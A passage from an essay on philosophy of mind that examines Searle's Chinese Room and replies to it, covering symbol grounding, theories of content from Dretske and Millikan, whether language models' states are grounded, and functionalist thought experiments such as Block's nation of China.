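The meaning of "hamburger" is harder to fix by its role in inferences. The Yale program SAM could infer that a customer who orders food usually eats it, but a program could make the same inference with a word for tea. Adding inferences about buns, beef and mustard narrows the possibilities, but each addition is another symbol whose role also has to be specified. Putnam's reshuffling leaves every inference unchanged, so the role alone can't determine which things the word refers to. A defender can accept this and deny that reference is all there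 is to meaning, or adopt a two-part theory in which the role provides one part of the meaning and causal connections the other.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, defended the stronger claim that syntax is enough for the semantics needed to understand a language. He called his view *syntactic semantics*. He argued that a thinker's ideas of things are inside the thinker along with the words, so connecting the word "water" with an idea of water relates two internal items, and a computer can relate its symbols in the same way. His example was Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to communicate after she realised that everything has a name.

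Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" differently and so talk past each other. Rapaport replied in *Yes, She Was!* (2010) that Ford had misunderstood his theory. But Rapaport and Searle could still mean different things by "syntax". If the word covers every relation among items in one head, then Searle never denied that syntax could suffice for understanding, because his premise concerned symbols handled purely by shape. Keller is also an awkward example for a theory about symbols alone, because her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

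### A man with a magnet in a dark room

The Churchlands did not claim that the room understands Chinese. They agreed with Searle that it doesn't, and thought that programs of the traditional kind had poor prospects for other reasons. Their complaint was that he could not know his premise to be true. In Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, they wrote that the premise was already carrying "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. They illustrated the fault with a parallel argument:

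1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.

It follows that electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. But light consists of electromagnetic waves, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864, so the third premise is false.

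An opponent of Maxwell could have supported that premise with a thought experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the man is producing electromagnetic waves and the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black. Maxwell would have to answer that the room does contain light, of a kind too feeble for human eyes. The opponent would laugh at this answer, but it is correct. The magnet moves too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one stroke a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long.

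The Churchlands compared Searle with people who had found it inconceivable that waves in the air could be sound, or that lifeless matter could be organised into something living. They argued that what people can imagine is a poor guide to what is true, especially when nobody has a good theory of the subject.

Searle replied that the comparison fails because physicists explain light by its causes. He argued that 0s and 1s, as symbols, have no causal powers except to bring about the next step when the machine runs, and that further research would not reveal any others. If the Churchlands meant the physical effects of the hardware, they were no longer defending strong AI, which treats the hardware as irrelevant.

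This reply identifies a real difference but does not justify the premise. Strong AI concerns running programs, and a running program organises many physical causes. The dispute is over whether some organisation of that kind amounts to meaning, and Searle does not settle it by remarking that the powers of 0s and 1s are already well known. A physicist in 1864 could have said the same about magnets, before it was generally accepted that light is an electromagnetic wave.

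The Churchlands' luminous room analogy shows that a room's apparent lack of understanding does not refute the claim that symbol manipulation can produce meaning, but the analogy gives no reason to accept that claim. Maxwell's main reason for identifying light with electromagnetic waves was that the speed he calculated for them matched the measured speed of light. Nobody had a comparable result linking symbol manipulation with meaning.

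### Matching two sets of numbers without a dictionary

Experiments have since supported McCarthy's claim that structure narrows down interpretation. An *embedding model* is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, often 768 of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually produce lists that look unrelated, even for the same sentence. To translate between two models' lists, engineers normally needed pairs of lists for the same texts, as a translator might use a dictionary.

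Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked without the pairs. They embedded a million short passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers with one model, and a million different passages with another. They then trained a system called vec2vec to translate between the two models' lists of numbers through a shared representation. They trained a second network to distinguish translated lists from genuine ones, and vec2vec to produce translations that the second network would mistake for genuine. They also trained vec2vec to recover the original list after translating it there and back, and to keep the lists for similar passages similar. When they left out either of these last two requirements, the translations they tested no longer identified the right passages at all.

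They then gave vec2vec one model's list for a new passage and checked whether its translation was closer to the other model's list for that passage than to the lists for 8,191 others. A random guess would almost never be right. Across the twenty pairings of five text models, vec2vec was right between 82% and 100% of the time. In six of the pairings, both models were built on the same underlying network, and their lists matched almost perfectly without any translation. In the other fourteen, untranslated lists almost never matched, so vec2vec must have found a structure that the models share. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which are simple operations such as rotating and stretching, to align the lists.

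The method has limits. Vec2vec was right 81% of the time when it had 50,000 passages from one of the models instead of a million, but only 1% of the time when it had 10,000. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. The two sets of passages also came from the same collection in the same language, so the two models were representing similar subject matter.

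Within those limits, the experiment is a striking case of codebreaking without a known language on either side. It supports McCarthy's view that rich patterns of use leave little room for rival ways of matching symbols. But it matches symbols with other symbols, not with the things they refer to. Someone could align two unlabelled maps of the same city, street by street, without learning which city they show. Putnam could also reshuffle what both maps refer to by the same rule, and the maps would still match.

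The result would bear more directly on Searle's premise if one of the models had learned from the things that the texts describe. One model that Jha and colleagues tested, CLIP, had learned partly from photographs, although in these tests it embedded sentences, not pictures. Vec2vec found the right match at most 35% of the time when translating from the text models into CLIP's numbers, and almost never for one text model. It did better in the other direction, reaching 72% for one model.

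## Do symbols gain meaning from contact with the world?

Some of Searle's listeners at Yale proposed putting the computer in the Chinese Room inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They said that such a robot, unlike Schank's program, would really understand. Searle called this the *robot reply*. The suggestion is similar to finding out which city an unlabelled map shows by walking through the streets with it.

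The reply is attractive because people seem to learn the meanings of words this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one, or at least heard people relate hamburgers to things we know.

### The man in the robot's head

Searle answered by moving the man into the robot. The man still matches Chinese symbols by following rules written in English. He doesn't know that some of the symbols now come from the camera, or that some he hands back make motors move the robot's limbs. A picture of a hamburger might reach him as a long row of 0s and 1s, which would mean no more to him than the Chinese character did. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the robot has the relevant mental states, and that the robot simply moves about because of its wiring and program.

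This answer has the same weakness as Searle's answer to the systems reply, because he infers what the robot lacks from what the man lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "I see you!", while the man, asked the same question by telephone in English, would complain that he sees only the same four walls. If the robot smashed much of Tokyo, the man would not be guilty, since he would know nothing about it. If the robot does see or intend anything, we would not expect the man to know, though these examples don't show that it does.

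Searle also said that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is not solely symbol manipulation, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He was right, and nobody can use the reply to defend strong AI as he defined it. But the concession doesn't weaken McCarthy's position, since he had never claimed that a program alone was enough for belief.

### Fodor and the right kind of cause

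The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, made the same concession openly in his 1980 commentary on Searle's article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that these would not run through a man in the robot's head. He admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, but he objected that Searle had found one connection of the wrong kind and concluded that none would work.

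Searle replied in "Intrinsic intentionality" that the same thought experiment applies to any connection Fodor might choose. No connection between the symbol for egg foo yung and egg foo yung itself would let the man know what the symbol means unless he were aware of that connection. But awareness is itself a form of intentionality, so an explanation that relied on it would assume what it was supposed to explain.

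This reply implies that a thinker must know how her thoughts are connected to the world. But a child can think about her cat without knowing about the retina and neurons that connect her thought to it. Searle could say that she is still aware of the cat. Fodor would then ask why this awareness could not consist in the right causal connection to the cat. Searle's thought experiment does not settle this question, because the man in the robot is looking for a meaning to attach to a symbol, whereas the child does not have to interpret her own thoughts.

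In 1991 Fodor changed his position and argued that the man is not running the program at all, because in a genuine case one symbol must cause the next without a person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of "zillions of criticisms" and said that Fodor gave no argument for it. Fodor did not need to exclude the man, because a person in the middle of a causal chain does not necessarily break it, even if he doesn't understand what he is passing on. A telegraph operator who knows no English can pass on a message about a shipwreck, and it will still be about the shipwreck when it arrives.

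### From information to mistakes

The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both tried to identify the right connections. In 1981, Dretske started with information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a tree's rings carry information about its age. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if the probability that *s* is F, given *r* and the background conditions, is 1.

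This definition makes no use of minds or interpreters, but it does not allow for error, and a belief must be able to be false. If a signal carries the information that there is a fire, there is a fire. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine carries no information that there is a fire, so it is not a false statement about one.

Suppose a state represents whatever usually causes it. If both horses and cows on a dark night make someone think "horse", the thought might mean *horse or cow on a dark night*, and then it would never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. He later proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses. On this view, cows make that person think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still prompt the thought if cows did not.

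Dretske's solution was to add functions. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much petrol is in the tank, so a gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents a half-empty tank. People give the gauge its function, but evolution and learning can give functions to states inside an animal. Suppose a bird becomes ill after eating an orange butterfly, and from then on a state that indicates orange butterflies makes it turn away from them. That state now controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicates. If a scrap of orange paper later triggers the state, the bird has mistaken the paper for a butterfly.

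Millikan explained what a sign means by how creatures use it. In her view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. Similarly, a sign represents what had to be true for its users' ancestors to benefit from responding to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

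In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that content requires both a causal relation that carries information and a history of selection or learning. Searle would not have agreed, because he held that things have functions only relative to an observer.

### A candle under the thermostat

McCarthy's example of fooling a thermostat is a good test of these theories. Suppose the room is at 17 °C and the thermostat is set to 20 °C. A child holds a candle under the thermostat and warms the air around its metal strip to 25 °C. The thermostat enters the state that McCarthy called the belief that the room is too hot. This state is false if it is about the room but true if it is about the air around the strip.

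On Dretske's definition of information, the thermostat's state cannot now carry the information that the room is hot, because the room is cold, but it can still carry the information that the air at the strip is hot. In a house where nobody put candles near the thermostat, it would carry both, since the strip would get hot only when the room did. So information alone does not determine which of the two the state represents. On Fodor's proposal, it seems to represent the air being hot, because the candle and a hot room both affect the thermostat only by heating the air around the strip.

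Dretske considered a similar case in nature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them to the surface. Their magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or they may be correctly representing the direction of the magnetic field, in which case the bacteria are just unlucky. Dretske saw no good reason to prefer the first description for such a simple creature. He thought the case for error was stronger if an animal could detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. The thermostat has only its strip, so on this view the candle does not clearly produce an error. Dennett's imaginary thermostat with eyes and ears would be a better candidate for error.

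Millikan's theory gives a definite answer in both cases. Following the magnet kept the bacteria's ancestors alive only when it led them to water with little oxygen, so the magnet represents the direction of such water. Shutting off the furnace serves its purpose only if the room is warm enough. Manufacturers kept copying thermostats that made rooms comfortable, and would soon have dropped one that only kept its own strip at 20 °C. The thermostat's state therefore represents the room's temperature, and it is false when the candle warms only the strip.

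Millikan's answer explains why we naturally say that the child has fooled the thermostat. But a repairman could reasonably say that nothing is wrong with the thermometer. Both descriptions can be right if the strip's job is to measure the air around it and the whole thermostat's job is to control the room's temperature. The candle then causes an error only in the second job, while a worn strip that bent too early would cause an error in both.

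This error is the thermostat's own only if its function is also its own. Dretske held that people assign instruments their functions, so on his theory the thermostat, like the fuel gauge, has only derived intentionality. On a theory like Millikan's, the boundary between original and derived intentionality is less clear, because the thermostat gets its function from a history of copying, although people did the copying and chose what to copy.

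### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings that did not depend on human interpreters. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount his illustration, in which a system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes it looks up leads only to other strings, so it could keep looking them up for ever without learning what any of them refers to. A codebreaker might get further, but only because she already knows another language.

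Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. The system would need *iconic representations*, which preserve the patterns that objects produce on its sensory surfaces, and *categorical representations*, which pick out the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. He expected neural networks to learn these features from examples. Once a system could recognise horses and stripes and had names for both, it could learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it saw. A symbolic program could combine the names, so the complete system would be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic processing.

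Harnad agrees with Searle that understanding takes more than running a program. He disagrees with Searle's stronger conclusions, arguing that computation may still be part of understanding and that researchers need not study the brain to find the rest. He distinguishes two forms of the Turing test. In the pen-pal version, a machine need only write like a person, while in the robotic version it must also be able to do everything people do with the objects around them.

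Harnad thinks Searle's argument works against a machine that passes the first test by computation alone, because Searle could carry out the whole program himself and report that he didn't understand. Searle could not do the same with a robot that passes the second test, because its camera turns light into electrical signals (*transduction*), and nobody can do that by following rules for symbols. If Searle only receives the camera's output, part of the system is still outside him.

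Harnad's argument is a better answer to Searle than the robot reply as Searle stated it, because it explains why the man's failure to understand Chinese is weaker evidence about a robot than about a program. But Searle could point out that lenses and light sensors are the parts of a robot least likely to understand Chinese. Harnad has shown that Searle's argument doesn't apply to a grounded robot, without showing that the robot understands.

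In *Harnad responds*, Harnad holds that only conscious thoughts have meaning in the full sense, and he doesn't claim that contact with the world would give a machine's symbols such meaning. A robot whose symbols were grounded in this contact would deal with cats and mats just as one would expect if its symbols referred to them, which is more than a dictionary can do. He leaves open whether its symbols would have meanings of their own or only a stronger kind of derived meaning, and thinks that neither logic nor experiment could decide.

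Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting a word to a sensory representation only connects one representation to another, which doesn't explain what either is about. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a neural network on recordings from millions of people, and it learns to predict the next few seconds of experience. The network would associate the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick, but it would never have interacted with a dog. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks internal connections are enough for meaning. It is less effective against Harnad's proposal, which requires a robot to sort and handle real objects.

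### Are language models grounded?

A *large language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually from an enormous amount of human writing. It turns words into lists of numbers called vectors. If it has been trained only on text, it seems to be in the same position as Harnad's learner with the dictionary.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a thought experiment about an intelligent octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It has never seen a coconut on a tree, and Bender and Koller expected it to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models' plausible answers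 to such questions cast doubt on that prediction, so in their version the castaways might never notice the change. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages are about coconuts.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world even if the model has learned only from text. They count five uses of the word "grounding" and concentrate on *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. In a blog post of the same name, they set out the two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

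They think models can meet the first condition through people. Writers see rain and dogs and write about them, so the world affects the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because others have told them about it. A model can likewise be connected to things in the world through a chain of testimony.

Their main example for the second condition is the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Human raters compare the model's answers, another network learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the model learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Truthfulness is usually one of the raters' standards, so training tends to preserve states that help the model get facts right. If the model later says something false, it has failed at something training selected it to do, and so has misrepresented the world. They argue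 more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough, as when a model learns to keep track of the board to predict the next legal move in a game.

The philosophy student Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that this kind of selection is too unlike the biological cases that made the theory credible. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows or pellets goes hungry. The detector's success depends on the flies themselves, whereas a language model succeeds when its words satisfy people. He concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from that of its raters.

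This raises the same problem as the candle. Suppose most raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and reward the model for that false answer. The model's state may represent what raters will approve of, just as the thermostat's state may represent only the air at its strip. If the raters look up the answer, their approval depends on the facts, and it is more plausible that training selected the state for tracking facts about Australia. So the case for grounding depends on how the raters judged answers, and may be stronger for some subjects than others.

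Cojocariu goes further and says that organisms achieve grounding through experience before they have language. A cat hunting a mouse is already connected to the mouse, and a child knows cats before she learns the word for them. He concludes that no verbal test can distinguish a grounded system from one that is merely good with words. He is right that conversation alone would be poor evidence. But he also requires encounters that matter to the organism and have a subjective side, which brings him close to Searle and Harnad. Someone who accepts Dretske's or Millikan's account of content has no obvious reason to add that requirement.

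Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asked how their models differed from a PID controller, a common industrial device that works like a more elaborate thermostat. People also adjust a PID controller until its internal states lead to successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states have content, because they do not claim that whatever has content also has a mind or understanding. McCarthy would welcome this result, since it allows a simple machine to have states that are about the world and can be false. Searle would say it shows that such content has little to do with belief.

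### What would pictures, tools and bodies add?

Many models now take in images, search the web, run programs or control robots. The theories differ on whether any of this brings the models' symbols closer to having meaning.

| Theory | Pictures | Tools, such as a web search | A robot body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | More symbols | More symbols | More symbols, some of which move limbs |
| Fodor in 1980 | Possible causal links to the things pictured | Possible links to current events, often through other people's words | Possible links in both directions, through sensing and acting |
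| Coelho Mollo and Millière, following theories like Dretske's and Millikan's | Content about the things pictured, if training selects states for tracking them | Content about what the tools report on, if training selects states for using it successfully | Content about the objects it handles, if training selects states that guide its actions |
| Harnad | Material for learning sensory categories | Little, if the results arrive as text | The ability to sort and handle real objects, which grounding requires |

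Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A network trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels. If engineers attach an already trained language model to a robot only to translate "fetch the cup" into commands for a separate controller, the robot's movements alone do not give the model new content.

They think the case is different for robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Engineers train these robots' networks together on images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and records of movements. Training preserves some states because they help the robot to act successfully, for instance to close its hand around a cup. These states are the best candidates so far for what Fodor had in mind. But Searle's man could still carry out the network's calculations without knowing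 that there was a cup.

Tools also make it harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the original model, to one part of the program built around it, or to the whole process as it runs. Suppose a child puts a candle under a thermometer, and a language model that reads the thermometer over the internet switches off the furnace. The model has correctly read the number it received, and the thermometer has correctly measured the air around it. If anything falsely represents the room as warm, it may be the whole arrangement.

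## Is the right functional organisation enough for belief?

If a thermometer, a language model and a furnace can together misrepresent a room, they do so because of what causes their state and what that state makes them do. Functionalists think a person's beliefs work the same way, so anything with the right organisation would believe that the room is too cold, whether it was made of neurons, chips or people with telephones. Searle thought organisation could never be enough, because brains produce beliefs through physical powers that another system with the same organisation might lack.

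### Defining a belief by what it does

A definition of this kind looks circular. What a belief leads a person to do depends on her desires, and what a desire leads her to do depends on her beliefs. Around 1970 David Lewis got round this with a technique that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised for scientific theories. Take a very small theory of why people carry umbrellas:

- Rain in front of a person's open eyes causes the belief that it is raining.
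- A soaking causes the desire to stay dry.
- The belief and the desire together cause the person to pick up an umbrella.

Now write x for the belief and y for the desire, and claim only that there are two states related in this way. Anna believes that it is raining if and only if:

∃x ∃y (rain in front of the eyes causes x, a soaking causes y, x and y together cause people to pick up umbrellas, and Anna is in x)

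Here "∃x" means "there is a state x such that". The formula mentions rain, soakings and umbrellas but no beliefs or desires, so the circularity is gone. It also handles a case that simple behaviourism cannot: Anna's brother, who enjoys getting wet, can be in x without being in y, so he can believe that it is raining and still leave his umbrella at home. Nobody has written a serious version, which would need thousands of clauses.

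McCarthy cited Putnam's work and, like functionalists, gave a second-order definition that covers a whole set of states together. But functionalist definitions describe the states' causes and effects, while many of McCarthy's criteria concern how reasonable the beliefs are.

This helps with the thermostat whose beliefs "too hot" and "too cold" were swapped, which McCarthy's criteria did not clearly rule out. If the belief that a room is too cold is by definition a state that cold rooms normally cause, the swapped version is wrong. Functionalists can also be stricter than McCarthy about what has beliefs. In people, the belief that a room is too cold combines with many other beliefs and desires. A functionalist who bases her definition of belief on human psychology can therefore say that a thermostat believes nothing, and still allow that a more elaborate machine might have beliefs.

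### A reply from Ohio State

The philosopher William Lycan defended this view in one of the 1980 commentaries, "The functionalist reply (Ohio State)". He agreed with Searle that neither the man with the rule book nor the robot with the man inside understands Chinese, and that thermostats have no beliefs. But he thought these examples were evidence only against behaviourism. A functionalist also requires a system to produce its behaviour in roughly the way people do, and a man looking up symbols in a book does not carry out the procedures that go on inside a Chinese speaker.

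The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Chinese room as an intended counterexample to both behaviourism and functionalism. Lycan argues that it counts against functionalism only if the program in the room has the right functional organisation. The Yale program SAM, which matched stories to scripts, almost certainly did not have it.

Searle answered that the choice of program makes no difference. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he still held that he could implement any program without understanding a word of Chinese. If so, the rule book could describe a Chinese speaker's own inner procedures in as much detail as anyone wished. Lycan would then have to accept that something in the room understands, or find a further difference between the room and the speaker.

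### Water pipes for neurons

Some of Searle's listeners at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that would simulate every firing at every synapse (the junction between two neurons) in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that anyone who denied that the machine understood the story would also have to deny that the speaker did. Searle called this the *brain simulator reply*.

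Searle thought this was an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, because the attraction of strong AI was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man operates a system of water pipes with a connection for each synapse. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could in principle do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

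The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the original room Searle could report that he himself did not understand, whereas with the pipes he relies on the feeling that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. David Cole tested this feeling by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Such neurons would find it just as implausible that together they understood English.

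Searle argued that the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's causal powers. The pipes illustrate this poorly, because water pressure is a cause. Suppose an engineer replaces the man with valves that open under pressure, so that the flow in one pipe starts the flow in the next, much as one neuron makes another fire. The system would then have the brain's pattern of causes as well as its formal structure. Its causes would still differ physically from the brain's, and Searle had to show that this difference matters.

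In the *combination reply*, people at Berkeley and Stanford imagined putting the simulated brain inside a robot that behaves just like a person, and considered the result as a single system. Searle granted that we would ascribe beliefs to the robot until we found a man inside shuffling symbols, and would then regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his response as "zero times three is naught". That is right only if the three replies being combined each fail for the same reason. Petrol, air and a spark can drive an engine together, though none can do so alone. The replies might likewise supply different things: a larger candidate for understanding, contact with the world, and the right organisation.

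The *many mansions reply*, also from Berkeley, is that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes belief requires, even if these devices are not computers. Searle objected only that this made strong AI trivial by redefining it as anything that artificially produces cognition.

### One neuron at a time

In his 1980 commentary, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pressed Searle on whether the brain's physical material matters. He imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells, one by one, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. You would probably go on speaking as you do now. But on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it", and what other people took for words would be only noises.

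The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this case with the Chinese Room. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons replace it with an artificial neuron linked by radio to a room where Searle sits, knowing nothing about Otto. When a light comes on, Searle operates valves and switches according to a program. The artificial neuron does just what the old one did, so the rest of Otto's brain works as before. As the disease spreads, Searle controls more and more of the artificial neurons that replace Otto's own. Nobody else notices a difference, and it is hard to say when Otto would.

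Searle could accept that chips might preserve meaning, because he allowed that silicon might have the necessary causal powers. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he imagined doctors gradually replacing his own brain with chips and described three possible results. His mental life might continue unchanged, which he thought very unlikely but could not rule out in advance. It might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that he heard his own voice report a red object when he could see nothing. Or it might continue while he lost control of his body, although Pylyshyn's chips would prevent this because they send the muscles the same signals as before.

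If the chips lack the powers, Searle must hold that meaning disappears somewhere between the first chip and the last. He need not say which chip removes it, because it might fade gradually. His difficulty is that the patient's behaviour shows no sign of this. Halfway through, she still says she understands every word, and her remaining neurons fire exactly as they would in a healthy brain. Either she has noticed a change and cannot do anything about it, or she has lost much of her understanding without noticing.

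Searle could accept either result, but both weaken his evidence in the Chinese room argument, which was the man's own view that he understood no Chinese. If people can be entirely wrong about whether they understand their native language, the man's view of his Chinese is less reliable. Searle might reasonably answer that a healthy man is a better witness than a patient whose brain is half chips, but this assumes that the chips damage understanding, which Pylyshyn's case was meant to test.

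The Australian philosopher David Chalmers imagined a quicker change, in which a person is switched back and forth between flesh and silicon. He thought it implausible that a basic mental property would come and go with the switch while her organisation stayed the same. His argument concerns conscious experience, but anyone who separates belief from consciousness should find it easier to accept that a belief survives the switch, since a belief need not involve any feeling that comes and goes.

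### A gymnasium and a nation

Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle about the Chinese room but expected more from systems that mimic the brain, where a great many simple units work at once and each does only a tiny part of the job.

Searle answered with the *Chinese gym*, an imagined hall full of people who speak only English. They each follow a small set of instructions in parallel, and together they produce good answers in Chinese. Searle argued that they don't understand Chinese, either individually or as a group. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

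The gym is a weaker example than the man who memorises the rule book, because nobody in it carries out the whole program. Each member can report only on his own part, like the students in Dneprov's stadium. The number of people needed is also hard to imagine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought simulating a brain this way would take about a hundred trillion people, and asked who could say that such a system wasn't conscious.

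Ned Block had imagined a similar crowd in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), two years before Searle's article. Every citizen of China gets a telephone and a list of numbers. A few start calling, and anyone whose phone rings calls the numbers on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make this pattern the same as the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. If pain is whatever plays the right causal role, the nation is in pain, even if no citizen is.

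Most people find this absurd, and functionalists have answered in two ways. Some accept the result and say it seems absurd because we are not used to minds with such large parts. Others describe the required organisation in finer detail. Andy Clark, following Lycan, allowed that a system might match a person in its large working units and yet feel nothing. He thought a functionalist should look at much smaller units, at the level of networks of neurons.

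Block was mainly interested in what it is like to have an experience, and his case is less troubling for the view that the right functional organisation is enough for belief. People readily say that a government believes an election will be close, and McCarthy thought it plainly true that the United States wanted Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait. Perhaps these remarks only describe governments as if they had beliefs and desires. But someone who is certain that China could not feel a toothache may be much less certain that it could not believe something.

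### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's other well-known machine was a counterexample to behaviourism. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he supposed that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking.

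Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge spoke only ten times and had only 100 remarks to choose from each time, the machine would have to be prepared for 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, different conversations. Block thought this did not matter, because behaviourists had made a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody can build can still be a counterexample to it.

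| Case | What matches a person | Which account it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Block's stored conversations | Replies | Behaviourism |
| The Chinese Room | Replies, and any inner procedures that the program shares with people | Behaviourism; functionalism too, if the program has the right organisation |
| The water pipes and the Chinese gym | Replies and the pattern of activity in the brain | Functionalism |
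| Block's population of China | The pattern of activity in the brain | Functionalism, mainly about conscious experience |

The stored conversations are a problem for McCarthy because his criteria put few limits on how a machine gets from one state to the next. Suppose the judge mentions that a certain restaurant closes on Mondays. One could stipulate that the machine believes this for the rest of the conversation unless the judge takes it back. Since the programmers chose sensible replies, this belief would change reasonably, fit the machine's other beliefs and agree with what it prints. Ascribing beliefs in this way might well satisfy McCarthy's criteria, even though the machine doesn't work anything out.

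A functionalist could object that no single state of the machine is the belief about the restaurant. The machine has only billions of separate places in the list, which an observer has grouped because they all come after the same remark. This objection seems right, but it requires a way to tell a real state from an observer's grouping. Searle's argument about the wall raises the same problem.

### Rainstorms and adding machines

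Searle held that the brain causes mental states and that they are features of the brain, a view he later called *biological naturalism*. He rejected functionalism without appealing to a soul. He compared intentionality with photosynthesis and lactation, since nobody expects a computer simulation of either process to produce sugar or milk. He also pointed out that a simulated fire burns nothing and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, and asked why anyone should suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

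One answer is that some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 2, it gets 4, just as the calculator does. A simulated game of chess can be a real game with a real winner. Robert Wilensky made the general point in 1980 that a simulation preserves some properties of the original and loses others. A program will lose understanding if understanding is a physical process like rain, but might keep it if understanding is a matter of handling information in the right way, and the rainstorm example doesn't show which it is.

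Searle could reply that the calculator doesn't really add. Fred Dretske agreed, holding that people do the adding and use the machine to do it. But on that view, neither a real calculator nor a simulated one adds, so the simulation loses nothing. Searle himself also wrote that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality. He would have to explain why having a belief is unlike having such a capacity, and the comparison with rain does not explain it.

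Pylyshyn thought the comparison with milk was no better. Milk is a substance, and chemists can say what is in it. He asked whether intentionality was also a substance that the brain secretes, which could be measured by titrating brain tissue. Searle meant only that both have biological causes, but the difference matters when a scientist asks whether something else could produce the same result. Searle said that whether Martians have intentionality is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry from that of chlorophyll. A chemist can test a strange green slime for photosynthesis by shining a light on it and looking for sugar, but nobody knows what to look for when testing for Searle's causal powers.

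Pylyshyn also asked whether the brain's powers belong to groups of cells, single neurons, proteins or atoms. He claimed that once Searle named a level, engineers could simulate it with the "wrong" stuff. Searle would say that this simulated the powers without duplicating them, but he could not say what duplicating them would add. Steven Pinker suspected that it would add nothing, because the brain gets its powers from the pattern of connections between its neurons. He recalled a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

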